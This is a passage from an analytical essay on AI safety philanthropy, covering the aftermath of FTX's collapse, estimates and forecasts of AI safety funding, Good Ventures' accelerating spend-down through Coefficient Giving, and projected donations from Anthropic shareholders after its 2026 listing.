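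A third commenter replied that FTX's support did not prove a project was good and that many projects might not find another funder for years. He preferred three-month exit grants to help people move on. This makes sense for the weakest projects, but the Future Fund's own staff had judged most of the grants worthwhile only months earlier, and three months is a short time to find a new donor. Asking the former team would have taken little effort and helped to tell the weak projects from the strong ones.

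Other funders offered smaller amounts:

- **Survival and Flourishing Fund:** Tallinn doubled the budgets for its quick "speculation grants". The extra money seems to have come mostly out of the fund's next regular round, and only charities or projects with a charity as host could receive it.
- **Nonlinear:** Nonlinear (2022), a small organisation in the same movement, offered Future Fund grantees less than $10,000 each. The money came from its own staff and other donors, not from FTX.
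- **Large private donors:** Open Philanthropy invited them to add money to its programme or to receive applications directly, with the applicants' permission. Open Philanthropy set the minimum at six figures, though its original call had asked for people seriously considering more than $250,000.

The share of the $90 million that these efforts replaced is hard to establish. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger listed the programme for FTX grantees among the year's work but gave no amount. Even 100 Nonlinear grants of the largest size would have covered only about 1 per cent of the gap.

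Open Philanthropy was the only one of these funders large enough to replace most of the money. It recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022. If about 30 per cent went to longtermist causes, in line with its historical share, that would be roughly $195 million. Replacing all $90 million of unpaid Future Fund grants would have raised that by almost half, just after its available assets had lost nearly half their value. It probably replaced much less, given its higher bar for funding and its warning about rejections.

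### FTX's Anthropic shares

FTX also invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. The Future Fund's grant totals don't include this investment, which was more than two and a half times the total Inside Philanthropy counted in Future Fund grants and 25 times the $20 million the fund had committed to AI by June 2022. Including it in a total for AI safety philanthropy would make FTX appear to be by far the largest donor in the field.

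The bankruptcy also affected FTX's investment in Anthropic and its grants differently. FTX had received shares for its $500 million, and after November 2022 the estate owned them and could sell them without asking Anthropic to return anything. In 2024 the estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). At that price, the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. A grant gave the estate nothing to sell, so it could recover the money only by asking the recipient to return it.

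The gains on Anthropic helped the estate repay FTX's customers, though only at the value of their accounts when FTX failed, which left out the later rise in bitcoin. As full repayment became likely in early 2024, one bankruptcy lawyer suggested that clawbacks might in theory go away. But whether FTX was insolvent depends on its finances when it made each payment, so a later boom in AI shares doesn't affect the answer. Effective Ventures had already repaid everything by then, and the estate was still pursuing Lightcone that June.

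## Estimates and forecasts made in 2023 and 2024

Eight months after FTX went bankrupt, Stephen McAleese published *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* for people seeking money to work on AI safety. To show how much the field received each year, he had to improve on very rough earlier estimates, which put spending at about $9 million in 2017, $40 million in 2019 and between $10 million and $50 million in 2020.

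### McAleese's count of July 2023

McAleese took his main figures from funders' grant databases. For 2022 he counted $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the Future Fund, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. A reader who was checking his arithmetic copied the yearly totals behind his chart into a comment. In millions of dollars, they were:

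| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 43 | 4 | 64 | 20 | 91 | 119 |

Large multi-year grants account for much of the variation. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.7 million, more than six times the median of $265,000.

McAleese estimated that funding rose by an average of about $13 million a year. He probably got this figure by fitting a straight line to the nine totals, which gives a rise of $13.2 million a year. Changes in individual years differed widely from this average. Funding fell in 2018 and 2020, then rose by $71 million in 2021. Without the $32 million from the Future Fund, which no longer existed, the line would rise by $11 million a year, about a sixth less.

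The $32 million was McAleese's own count from the Future Fund's database up to August 2022, whereas the fund had reported $20 million by June. He left out later grants because he believed recipients had to return money granted after 11 August. But the estate could pursue gifts from the previous two years, so recipients might have had to return earlier grants too.

McAleese warned that $32 million could be too high if many of the grants went unpaid. If the fund left AI grants unpaid at the same rate as its other grants, only about $17 million reached recipients, and the 2022 total falls to about $104 million.

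He estimated that other sources would add about $45 million in 2023, most of it spent on safety teams at AI companies. Universities and the US National Science Foundation accounted for $11 million. The university estimate was little more than a guess, because his model's results ranged from $220,000 to $64 million depending on whose research counted as AI safety.

### Forecasts for 2023 and 2024

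McAleese expected the main funders to give about 30 per cent less in 2023 than in 2022. He later counted $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, a total 32 per cent below 2022. The forecast was very accurate, at least by his own count. It was also fairly easy to make, because the loss of the Future Fund alone implied a fall of 27 per cent and he could already see grants from the first half of the year.

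A reader of the overview then made a table of expected funding for 2024. McAleese posted his own count for that year in January 2025. Both are in millions of dollars.

| Source of money | Reader's forecast | McAleese's count |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 |
| AI companies | 30 | 12.9 (grants only) |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 20 | 13.2 (through his fund) |
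| UK government taskforce | 20 | Not counted |
| National Science Foundation | 5 | 10 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 |
| Others | 2 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **189** | **111.2** |

The totals aren't a fair test of the forecast because they cover different things. The reader included the cost of company safety teams and a share of the British taskforce's £100 million, without knowing how many years that money had to last. For the five funders that both tables cover properly, the forecast was $137 million and the count was about $96 million, or 70% of the forecast.

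Most of that shortfall comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had received a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. The reader knew roughly how large the donation was but had to guess how fast the institute would spend it. The reader valued it at $600 million, assumed the institute could sell it for $300 million, and spread the money over ten years, which gave $30 million a year. Somebody in the discussion had already doubted that the institute would spend anywhere near that much, and McAleese found grant programmes worth only about $5 million.

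The reader projected from past grants that Open Philanthropy would give $80 million. That looks somewhat too high against McAleese's count of $63.6 million. But the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million, which would make the forecast less than half the actual total.

### The missing $104 million

The funder's figure of $168 million is 2.6 times McAleese's. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the funder's figure covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and supporting the organisations they work in. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* put its commitments to technical safety research alone at roughly $50 million. McAleese's count was 27 per cent higher than that. If the two statements define technical research the same way, the other $118 million went to security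 and fieldbuilding.

Open Philanthropy ran much of its fieldbuilding through a separate programme for global catastrophic risks, so an outsider who counts only grants labelled as AI risk will miss those grants. For example, FAR.AI researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, but Open Philanthropy filed a three-year, $2.16 million grant to it under the separate programme, according to a grant record copied in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*. Differing definitions may also have the opposite effect, since McAleese may have counted some AI policy grants, which the $168 million doesn't obviously include.

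Some grants never appear in the database because Open Philanthropy generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors provided about 15 per cent of what it raised or directed in 2024, which fits Berger's later statement that such money more than doubled to over $200 million in 2025. If they also provided 15 per cent of AI funding, about $25 million of the $168 million was missing for this reason. The figure could easily be lower, because one of the year's main projects with other donors was a $104 million fund against lead poisoning.

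Late publication is harder to measure. McAleese made his count in January 2025, only weeks after the year ended, and nobody seems to have published how many grants the database still lacked. A comment on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) suggests that the database was at one point missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The post's author first concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had declined steadily since 2022, but dropped that conclusion after allowing for unpublished grants and adding more funders.

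Most AI grants probably appear in the database eventually. By November 2026, the 2025 total listed under its main AI fund was 92 per cent of the amount Coefficient Giving reported, although the two categories don't match exactly.

These figures allow a rough division of the gap. Suppose first that the database lacked only other donors' money when McAleese looked, and then that it lacked half of all the grants he was trying to count. (The decimals are there only to make the columns add up.)

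| $ million | Other donors' money missing | Half of the grants missing |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| Late or unlisted grants | 25.2 | 63.6 |
| Wider definition | 79.2 | 40.8 |
| **Coefficient Giving's figure** | **168.0** | **168.0** |

On these assumptions, the wider definition accounts for between 39 and 76 per cent of the gap, and late or unlisted grants account for the rest. A more precise split would need a copy of the database from January 2025 and a list of the grants that make up the $168 million.

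Anyone forecasting 2025 funding could therefore choose between starting points that differed by more than a factor of two. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments roughly doubled in 2025, to $351 million. Someone who correctly predicted a doubling but started from McAleese's $63.6 million would have forecast $127 million and looked badly wrong. Growth from his count to $351 million would appear to be 5.5-fold.

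This also makes the Metaculus forecasters look better. Their early 2025 median of $65 million was almost exactly the figure McAleese had just found for 2024 in the public database, so a careful forecaster could have believed that $65 million meant no change from 2024.

### Short of money and short of staff

Several funders were running out of money for new grants while McAleese was measuring past ones. The Long-Term Future Fund spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023 and had $992,870.53 left on 3 July, according to its *April 2023* (2023). It wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. It had also raised its standard for grants to a level that would have ruled out 28 per cent of those it made earlier in 2022.

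The fund was also trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, which offered to ease the change by adding $2 for every $1 from small donors over six months, up to $3.5 million. In September, the fund manager Linchuan Zhang still expected the fund to fall short by $450,000 a month over the next half-year, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build the effective altruism movement, by $550,000 a month. Together, the two funds needed another $6 million.

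Five new grantmakers had started since the beginning of the year: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting programme, the Foresight Institute's AI safety fund, the Nonlinear Network and Meta Charity Funders. Apart from the Nonlinear Network, whose budget wasn't public, they planned to give between $8.5 million and $9.7 million in total. Some of this wasn't new money, because Lightspeed accounted for $5 million of it and its main backer, Jaan Tallinn, already funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

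About 600 people and organisations asked Lightspeed for roughly $150 million, 30 times what it had. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in July that grantmakers used to lack good projects and now mostly lacked money, though he was relying largely on word of mouth. Lightspeed's applications are weak evidence of a funding shortage, since they don't show how many of the rejected projects deserved a grant.

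In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote that all of the organization's AI teams were quite understaffed and couldn't evaluate every plausible grant. She was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety. The wider catastrophic risks team was trying to fill 16 jobs.

A researcher could go without funding because Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, had too few staff to review proposals. More money at Open Philanthropy would not have helped that researcher much, but a small donation from someone with time to read the proposal might have.

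Open Philanthropy largely confirmed Cotra's account in its early 2025 review. It had failed to hire a senior specialist for technical safety, and it now considered its 2024 spending in that area too slow. It also said that its disappointment with earlier technical grants had held spending down, which Cotra's account left out, and that it had not adjusted quickly enough as better AI systems made this research more useful.

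### Todd's case for giving sooner

In late 2024, Benjamin Todd argued that good AI safety projects lacked funding, three years after he had warned of a funding surplus. He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gave out more than $19 million in that round, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, and still couldn't support everything its recommenders liked.

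Todd explained that Good Ventures supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic money but had stopped funding several kinds of work. Other projects couldn't or wouldn't take its money, such as political campaigns, which can't accept money from foundations, and some think tanks outside the United States, which didn't want to appear influenced by an American funder. Todd guessed that the affected organisations could apply for only about a quarter of the available money, and that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get a grant.

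He expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, partly because AI safety was becoming a mainstream concern. If so, a dollar given immediately would do more than one given later. One reader sold $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than he otherwise would have, so that he could donate quickly.

The argument depends on the new donors arriving. If they never came, the gaps would remain and a patient donor would lose much less by waiting. Todd said he was pretty uncertain about this.

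### Which forecasts did better

Forecasts that identified a cause generally got the direction right, but those that extrapolated from past totals did badly once Open Philanthropy changed its plans. McAleese's fitted line reaches about $118 million in 2024. His counts for Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund total $81 million, or 0.69 times that amount. With Open Philanthropy's own figure in place of his, the total is $185 million, or 1.57 times the fitted amount.

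For 2025 the line gives $131 million, less than a quarter of the $554 million that Manifund listed for eight funders in mid-2026. McAleese never offered the line as a forecast, but a forecast based on his average rise would have been much too low.

Open Philanthropy gave a better clue in a 2023 job advertisement for its AI governance team, which mentioned an aim of giving more than $100 million a year. McAleese expected Open Philanthropy to spend about $50 million on AI safety that year. Organizations often miss their aims, but this one came from the people who would make the grants, and their AI commitments passed $100 million in 2024.

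The Long-Term Future Fund's warning about its cash also proved correct. Its grants across all causes fell from about $10 million in 2022 to $6.7 million in 2023 and $5.4 million in 2024, below the $8.4 million it had planned to spend that year. A fund can predict a shortage from its bank balance and monthly costs much more reliably than it can predict how donors will respond.

Predictions about new donors have had mixed results. In autumn 2023, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave a 45 per cent chance that, by the end of 2024, a new donor would be giving at least $50 million a year to work on existential risks or other longtermist causes. Manifund's figures for 2025 show no such donor. Apart from Coefficient Giving, only Longview reached $50 million, and it mostly directs other people's money.

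Todd's later forecast looks better. In mid-2026, Manifund expected funders other than Coefficient Giving to provide about $780 million for AI safety that year, up from roughly $154 million in 2025. However, $350 million of that comes from doubling Longview's total for the first half of the year, and another $250 million is a guess based on $130 million in grants the OpenAI Foundation had announced. The Navigation Fund, the donor Todd gave as an example, seems to have dropped its plan to give $20 million a year.

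Todd also predicted that the new money would fill particular gaps. A yearly total can't confirm this. Checking it would require a list of the organisations Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 and a record of who funds them now.

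## Good Ventures' spend-down and Coefficient Giving's growth

Open Philanthropy's changes of plan that upset forecasts after 2023 depended heavily on how fast Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna wanted to give away their fortune. The couple have long intended to do so within their lifetimes, but that leaves the timing open by decades, and even their own grantmaker has underestimated how quickly they would speed up their giving.

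### From the Giving Pledge to a "spend-down rate"

Moskovitz and Tuna were among the first donors to sign the Giving Pledge. Tuna, who was 25, is the youngest person ever to sign it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cari Tuna*.

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started slowly. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) describes a debate about how much the foundation should give so early in its life. The Chronicle's *Facebook Fortune*, a profile from around the same time, reported that Open Philanthropy had granted $15.4 million so far and that its giving would eventually peak at "hundreds of millions of dollars annually". Coefficient Giving now expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI alone in 2026.

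By late 2025 the couple wanted to give away the vast majority of the fortune as quickly as they could, but it kept growing. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that they had given more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Moskovitz still had about $11 billion, Good Ventures held roughly $10 billion, and the couple had more in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose money donors cannot take back. In December, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly half since the end of 2023.

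Tuna told Stanford PACS in 2026 that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate", meaning they would soon be giving money away faster than their fortune grows. She regretted acting slowly on lead poisoning, which her grantmakers had identified in 2019 as a possible cause to fund. The couple don't appear to have published a yearly target or a deadline for giving all the money away, so outsiders have to infer their pace from the grants.

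### How long a fortune lasts

Call the fortune W, its yearly return g and the amount its owners give each year S. The fortune earns gW a year, so it shrinks only if S is greater than gW. If g and S stay constant, it then lasts

T = −ln(1 − gW/S) / g years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a fortune of $12 billion earns 4 per cent and its owners give away $2 billion a year. In the first year it earns $480 million and falls to about $10.5 billion. In the second it earns about $420 million and falls to about $8.9 billion. The return shrinks each year, and the money runs out after about 7 years, compared with 6 if it had earned nothing.

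The table shows how the answer changes with the rate of return, again assuming gifts of $2 billion a year. The $21 billion column roughly matches the combined holdings of Moskovitz and Good Ventures in November 2025.

| Yearly return | $12 billion lasts | $21 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | 4.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 0% | 6.0 years | 10.5 years |
| 4% | 6.9 years | 13.6 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years | 22.9 years |
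| 12% | 10.6 years | For ever |

The return matters much more for the larger fortune. If the return is above about 9.5 per cent a year, gifts of $2 billion a year would never use up $21 billion. Good Ventures' available assets grew by about 22 per cent a year between the end of 2023 and December 2025, after grants, though some of that growth may be money the couple moved into the foundation. If such growth continued, they would have to give away several billion dollars a year just to stop the fortune growing.

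A constant return is unrealistic for a fortune built on technology shares. If the $12 billion halved on the first day and earned 4 per cent after that, it would last 3.2 years instead of 6.9. Moskovitz's wealth fell by over 40 per cent in the year to November 2022, according to Inside Philanthropy's figures.

By the same formula, owners who give away 5 per cent of their original fortune every year and earn a 4 per cent return run out after 40 years. Tuna was 40 and Moskovitz 41 in November 2025, so giving about $1.05 billion a year would use up $21 billion when they were around 80. Keeping their lifetime promise therefore doesn't require giving $2 billion a year or more, so the promise can't be the reason they would give that much.

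### The 2021 forecasts of a distant spend-down

Dillon had read the 2021 Metaculus forecasts as ruling out a spend-down before the 2030s, and the median forecast was that Good Ventures would first give 5 per cent of Moskovitz's wealth in 2036. That timetable was slow but compatible with the promise, because giving at that rate from 2036, with a 4 per cent return, would use up the money around 2076, when the couple would be in their early nineties.

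Dillon's reading held through 2025. Good Ventures supplied about $800 million of the money Coefficient Giving directed that year, or 3.8 per cent of $21 billion. Forbes India's figure of $600 million would be 2.9 per cent. Both amounts are less than a 4 per cent return on $21 billion would produce.

In 2026 Good Ventures is probably giving away more than a normal return on its money, at least four years before forecasters expected it to. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI work this year. It had also committed over $150 million to biosecurity by September and funded $373 million of grants recommended by GiveWell by the end of November. Together these come to more than $1.5 billion, or over 7 per cent of a $21 billion fortune, before counting other causes such as farm animal welfare and scientific research. Other donors paid for some of this, and some of the grants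 cover several years. The fortune could still be growing if technology shares have had another very good year.

The 2036 forecast is harder to score because "Moskovitz's wealth" can mean two things. If it means only his personal fortune of $11 billion, 5 per cent is $550 million, and Good Ventures had passed that by 2025. It may have passed 5 per cent in 2022, when Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants and Inside Philanthropy put his personal wealth at $12 billion. If so, that was largely because a falling share price had reduced his wealth. If the foundation's assets count too, the threshold is $1.05 billion, and Good Ventures probably crossed it in 2026. On either definition, the median forecast was about ten years too late, or more.

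### AI grants from 2024 to 2026

These are the amounts that Coefficient Giving committed, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |

AI commitments doubled in 2025 and are on course to almost triple in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

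Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, reported that funding for technical safety research rose in 2025 from $46 million to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants. If the totals in the table include those figures, technical research accounted for about 60 per cent of the overall increase.

The growth in 2026 has come much more from large grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks date from this year. The largest is the $160 million for Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. A few grants can therefore account for most of the total in a month like August.

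Many large grants cover several years, so the total committed each year exceeds what recipients spend. The latest grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI together add at least $138 million to commitments but pay for about $58 million of work a year. AI safety organisations will probably spend well under $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's money in 2026, even if it commits more than $1 billion.

### The warning in the March 2026 letter

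On 12 March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI giving might not "actually increase dramatically in 2026". He hoped it would, but if he had to choose, he would prefer growth in later years.

Berger's reason was staff time. A grantmaker can increase an existing recipient's budget fairly quickly, but helping to start a new organisation takes far more work per dollar at first. Berger thought this work could be more worthwhile later because the new organisation might go on to use large sums. He expected some of his teams to concentrate on starting organisations in preparation for 2027 and 2028, which could have kept the 2026 total down.

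Within six months Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its AI commitments. Berger had said only that growth might be modest and gave no probability, so this is a mild miss by usual forecasting standards. It is more notable because he ran the organisation, ten weeks of the year had already passed, and he knew that Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate". Dillon had wished for an internal projection in 2021, but on this evidence even an internal view of the current year can be badly wrong.

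The trade-off Berger described was weaker than he feared. His colleagues spent less time on each grant, and they gave at least one new organisation a very large sum at the start. Resolution's grant is almost half of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025.

### Why the plans changed

The first reason Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post gives is that many experts now expect transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the world drastically, sooner than they did before. The organization's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking had come to agree after watching AI agents write software, revenue grow at the leading companies, and the tools improve in daily use. If the most important years are close, money that arrives in the 2030s may come too late.

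Berger had changed his mind too. He used to begin each year half expecting AI progress to slow down, but it didn't. He also pointed out that extrapolating from recent gains in this way can drive financial bubbles. Tuna, who had spent most of her time on global health, told Stanford PACS that no single argument had persuaded her. She had watched the evidence build up and trusted the colleagues closest to it.

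The second reason is that Coefficient Giving expects money from other donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use it, although, according to the post, nobody knows how much will come or when.

Faster approval made the larger total possible. A typical grant now needs agreement from the grantmaker who investigated it and one other person, and the investigations are shorter. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after first talking with him. It is too early to know whether the lighter checks have led to grants for weak projects.

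Even so, staff time remains the main limit on its impact. Berger aimed to hire about 70 people in 2026, but AI companies can offer some of the same candidates millions of dollars a year. Three of his longest-serving AI strategists, including Ajeya Cotra, left in 2025. Coefficient Giving now encourages strong grantees to ask for more money, partly for computing power and higher salaries. This lets it give more per hour of staff time but favours organisations it already knows.

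### The commitments to GiveWell

Global health giving rose even faster, so reasons specific to AI safety can't be the whole explanation. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for charities GiveWell would recommend in 2026. It expected this to be a little over 10 per cent of its giving that year, which implies a total of about $1.6 to $1.7 billion. In July it raised the amount to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade.

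Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says the main reason for the increase was the expectation of more money in future years. Grantmakers fund the best projects first, so an extra dollar does more good when funding is scarce, and a donor who expects more funding later should spend sooner. The second reason was progress in AI, partly because safe and powerful AI could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less aid later. The third was Good Ventures' long-standing preference for faster spending.

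Spending more meant accepting less benefit per dollar. Coefficient Giving raised the amount it was willing to pay to save a year of healthy life from about $50 to $100. GiveWell also lowered its standard, from eight times its benchmark to six.

The July announcement called the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". On 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's ordinary grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028, bringing the three-year total to $4.5 billion. The average for 2027 and 2028 is $1.75 billion a year, well above the level that was meant to be a one-off.

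Reid also wrote that the couple's wish to spend faster was now the main cause, with the expected money from other donors as one argument for doing so. The explanation no longer included AI progress. To predict the November commitment, a forecaster would therefore have needed to know what the couple wanted more than how any market would perform.

Three internal expectations failed within a year, all in the same direction:

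| Date | What Coefficient Giving expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 | $1 billion by July |
| March 2026 | AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 | On track for over $1 billion by September |
| July 2026 | The GiveWell increase would be a one-off | $3.5 billion more in November |

The July post also warned that volatile assets made the best path of spending very hard to predict, and that Coefficient Giving could become a far larger or far smaller supporter of GiveWell. Insiders' forecasts are also sometimes too high. In April 2023, GiveWell's median projection for 2024 was $421 million from other donors, but it raised $307 million from them, or 73 per cent of that.

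Critics of the $1 billion commitment mostly thought the grants would do a great deal of good, but their main complaint was that it concentrated funding. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving were already the two largest funders of this kind, and now both depended on the same volatile wealth. If GiveWell underrated some type of project, fewer other funders would be left to correct the mistake. One critic, who ran a charity that GiveWell had supported, feared that pressure to move money quickly would favour big international organisations over small experimental ones and leave less room for the slow work of checking results.

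Another critic suggested that people giving millions should give elsewhere, because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion roughly equalled everything GiveWell expected to grant in 2026. This critic had an interest in a fund that could benefit if they did. The argument also assumes that GiveWell can't find many more good projects. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this assumption, since GiveWell granted $418 million in all of 2025 and had already granted more than $400 million in 2026 by July.

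But the later figures partly support the critic. GiveWell can evidently grow quickly, though not as quickly as the commitments have. By 30 November, with a month to go, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 GiveWell-recommended grants worth about $373 million, leaving almost two-thirds of the $1 billion unused. The $373 million is still more than twice the original $175 million, which Coefficient Giving had doubted GiveWell could spend in full that year.

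Coefficient Giving can also expand its global health giving with little extra work by relying on GiveWell, which will itself make the grants from the new malaria money. AI safety lacks this advantage because it has no outside evaluator of GiveWell's size. Berger doubted in March that moving grantmakers from his payroll to somebody else's saves much effort overall, but it would at least reduce his own staff's work.

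### What happens to recipients afterwards

A fast spend-down gives recipients more money now and less later. Whether they can cope depends mostly on whether other donors take over.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Good Ventures has $4 billion to give over two years and expects new donors to give $2 billion in the second year.

| Good Ventures gives | Total in year 1 | Year 2 if new donors come | Year 2 if they don't |
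|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, then $2 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| $3 billion, then $1 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |

Giving early keeps funding steady at $3 billion a year if the new donors come. Otherwise, recipients lose two-thirds of their funding after they have expanded to use it.

In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) judged that future funding was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be "low or zero". It still preferred to spend now and correct course later. This is reasonable for a funder, which can hold back next year's money. A recipient can't adjust as easily once it has hired people, raised salaries and signed leases. A shortfall is also more urgent for a recipient than a surplus, because it can save extra money but has to keep paying its staff.

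The donors Coefficient Giving is counting on have only just become able to give on a large scale, and some may not be able to yet. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported Berger's view that AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since gone public, but many of its employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

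If Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding went back from $1 billion a year to its 2025 level of $351 million, other funders would need to add about $650 million to keep total commitments steady. That is equal to most of the roughly $780 million that Manifund expected from all of them together in 2026.

Multi-year grants give recipients some protection. Redwood has money for two years and Epoch for three, so neither should face a sudden loss of funding in 2027. But when a funder signs many large grants in the same year, many of them run out at about the same time. A large share of the field could be looking for new money in 2028 and 2029, when a faster spend-down might leave Good Ventures with less to give.

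## Forecasts of donations from Anthropic and OpenAI wealth

Coefficient Giving has sped up its spending partly because it expects shareholders in AI companies to become major donors. Forecasts of what they will give have risen steeply since late 2025, mainly because the companies' valuations have. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price. Depending on what the founders do, that could provide less than $100 million or about $4 billion a year for AI safety.

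### Forecasts made before the listing

In December 2025, Anthropic was reportedly considering a public listing at a valuation of around $300 billion. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, thought a lot of money might soon reach the causes he supported, because many Anthropic employees shared his outlook. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he concluded his own donations would do more good before the new money arrived than after. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A $100,000 gift would make up 9 per cent of the charity's budget if given this year, but only 1 per cent if given next year.

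Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that it could take a long time to go public, and that its employees could prefer other causes. At the time, traders on Manifold put the median date for a public listing at June 2027.

Online commenters disagreed widely that winter about the amounts. One expected dozens of software engineers, perhaps a few hundred, to each give between several hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year. That commenter thought the new donations would very likely match the Survival and Flourishing Fund's roughly $30 million a year by the end of 2026, but saw only a small chance that they would match GiveWell's roughly $200 million.

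Another participant predicted new money on the scale of ten Open Philanthropys within two to six years. He assumed employees owned 6 per cent of a company worth $350 billion, or $21 billion, and thought the true share could be two or three times as high. A sceptic replied that if people sympathetic to effective altruism owned half of the $21 billion and gave away half of that, the total would be about $5 billion, or roughly one Open Philanthropy. The optimist said he had meant to convey how different the field would feel, not to give a careful estimate, but he offered an even bet that the movement's yearly giving would pass $10 billion by the end of 2031.

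In March 2026, Transformer estimated that the donations pledged by Anthropic's seven founders were worth $37.8 billion. Investors had just valued the company at $380 billion, and Forbes estimated that each founder owned about 1.8 per cent of it. The 80 per cent pledged from each stake came to about $5.4 billion.

Anthropic was also letting current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. One adviser to AI safety donors, relying partly on private information, wrote that staff sold about $5 billion for themselves. The donor-advised funds holding their charitable shares sold only about $250 million, because Anthropic or the funds' provider had capped the amount. The adviser concluded that nearly all large donations would have to wait for a public listing, and that within three to nine months of one, staff would probably be giving at least as much to longtermist causes as Coefficient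 Giving does.

In May, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Her estimate is an annual amount for the whole industry, whereas Transformer's similar figure of $37.8 billion is the total that seven founders have promised to give over an unstated number of years. Spread over ten years, that total would come to about $3.8 billion a year, or about a tenth of her estimate.

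### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion, more than any previous listing (Anthropic, 2026). The proceeds go to the company rather than to charity. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale alongside it.

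The $1.5 trillion valuation in most reports is "fully diluted", meaning it counts shares the company has promised as well as those it has issued. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that on the following day, at a share price of $87.28, the company was worth about $1.6 trillion fully diluted and about $1.2 trillion counting only issued shares. Anyone who multiplies a founder's percentage by the company's value needs to know which total the percentage refers to, because the fully diluted value is about a third higher.

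The price then moved so much that reports went out of date within days. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* gives a first-day close of $97.17. The shares first closed below the $83 offer price on 24 November, at $81.91, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. They fell as low as $73.85 before recovering to just over $121 on 3 December, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* gives a price of $126 the next day.

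| | Share price | Founders' pledges, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | 112 |
| Close on 19 November | $97.17 | 131 |
| Close on 24 November | $81.91 | 111 |
| Lowest price | $73.85 | 100 |
| 4 December | $126.00 | 170 |

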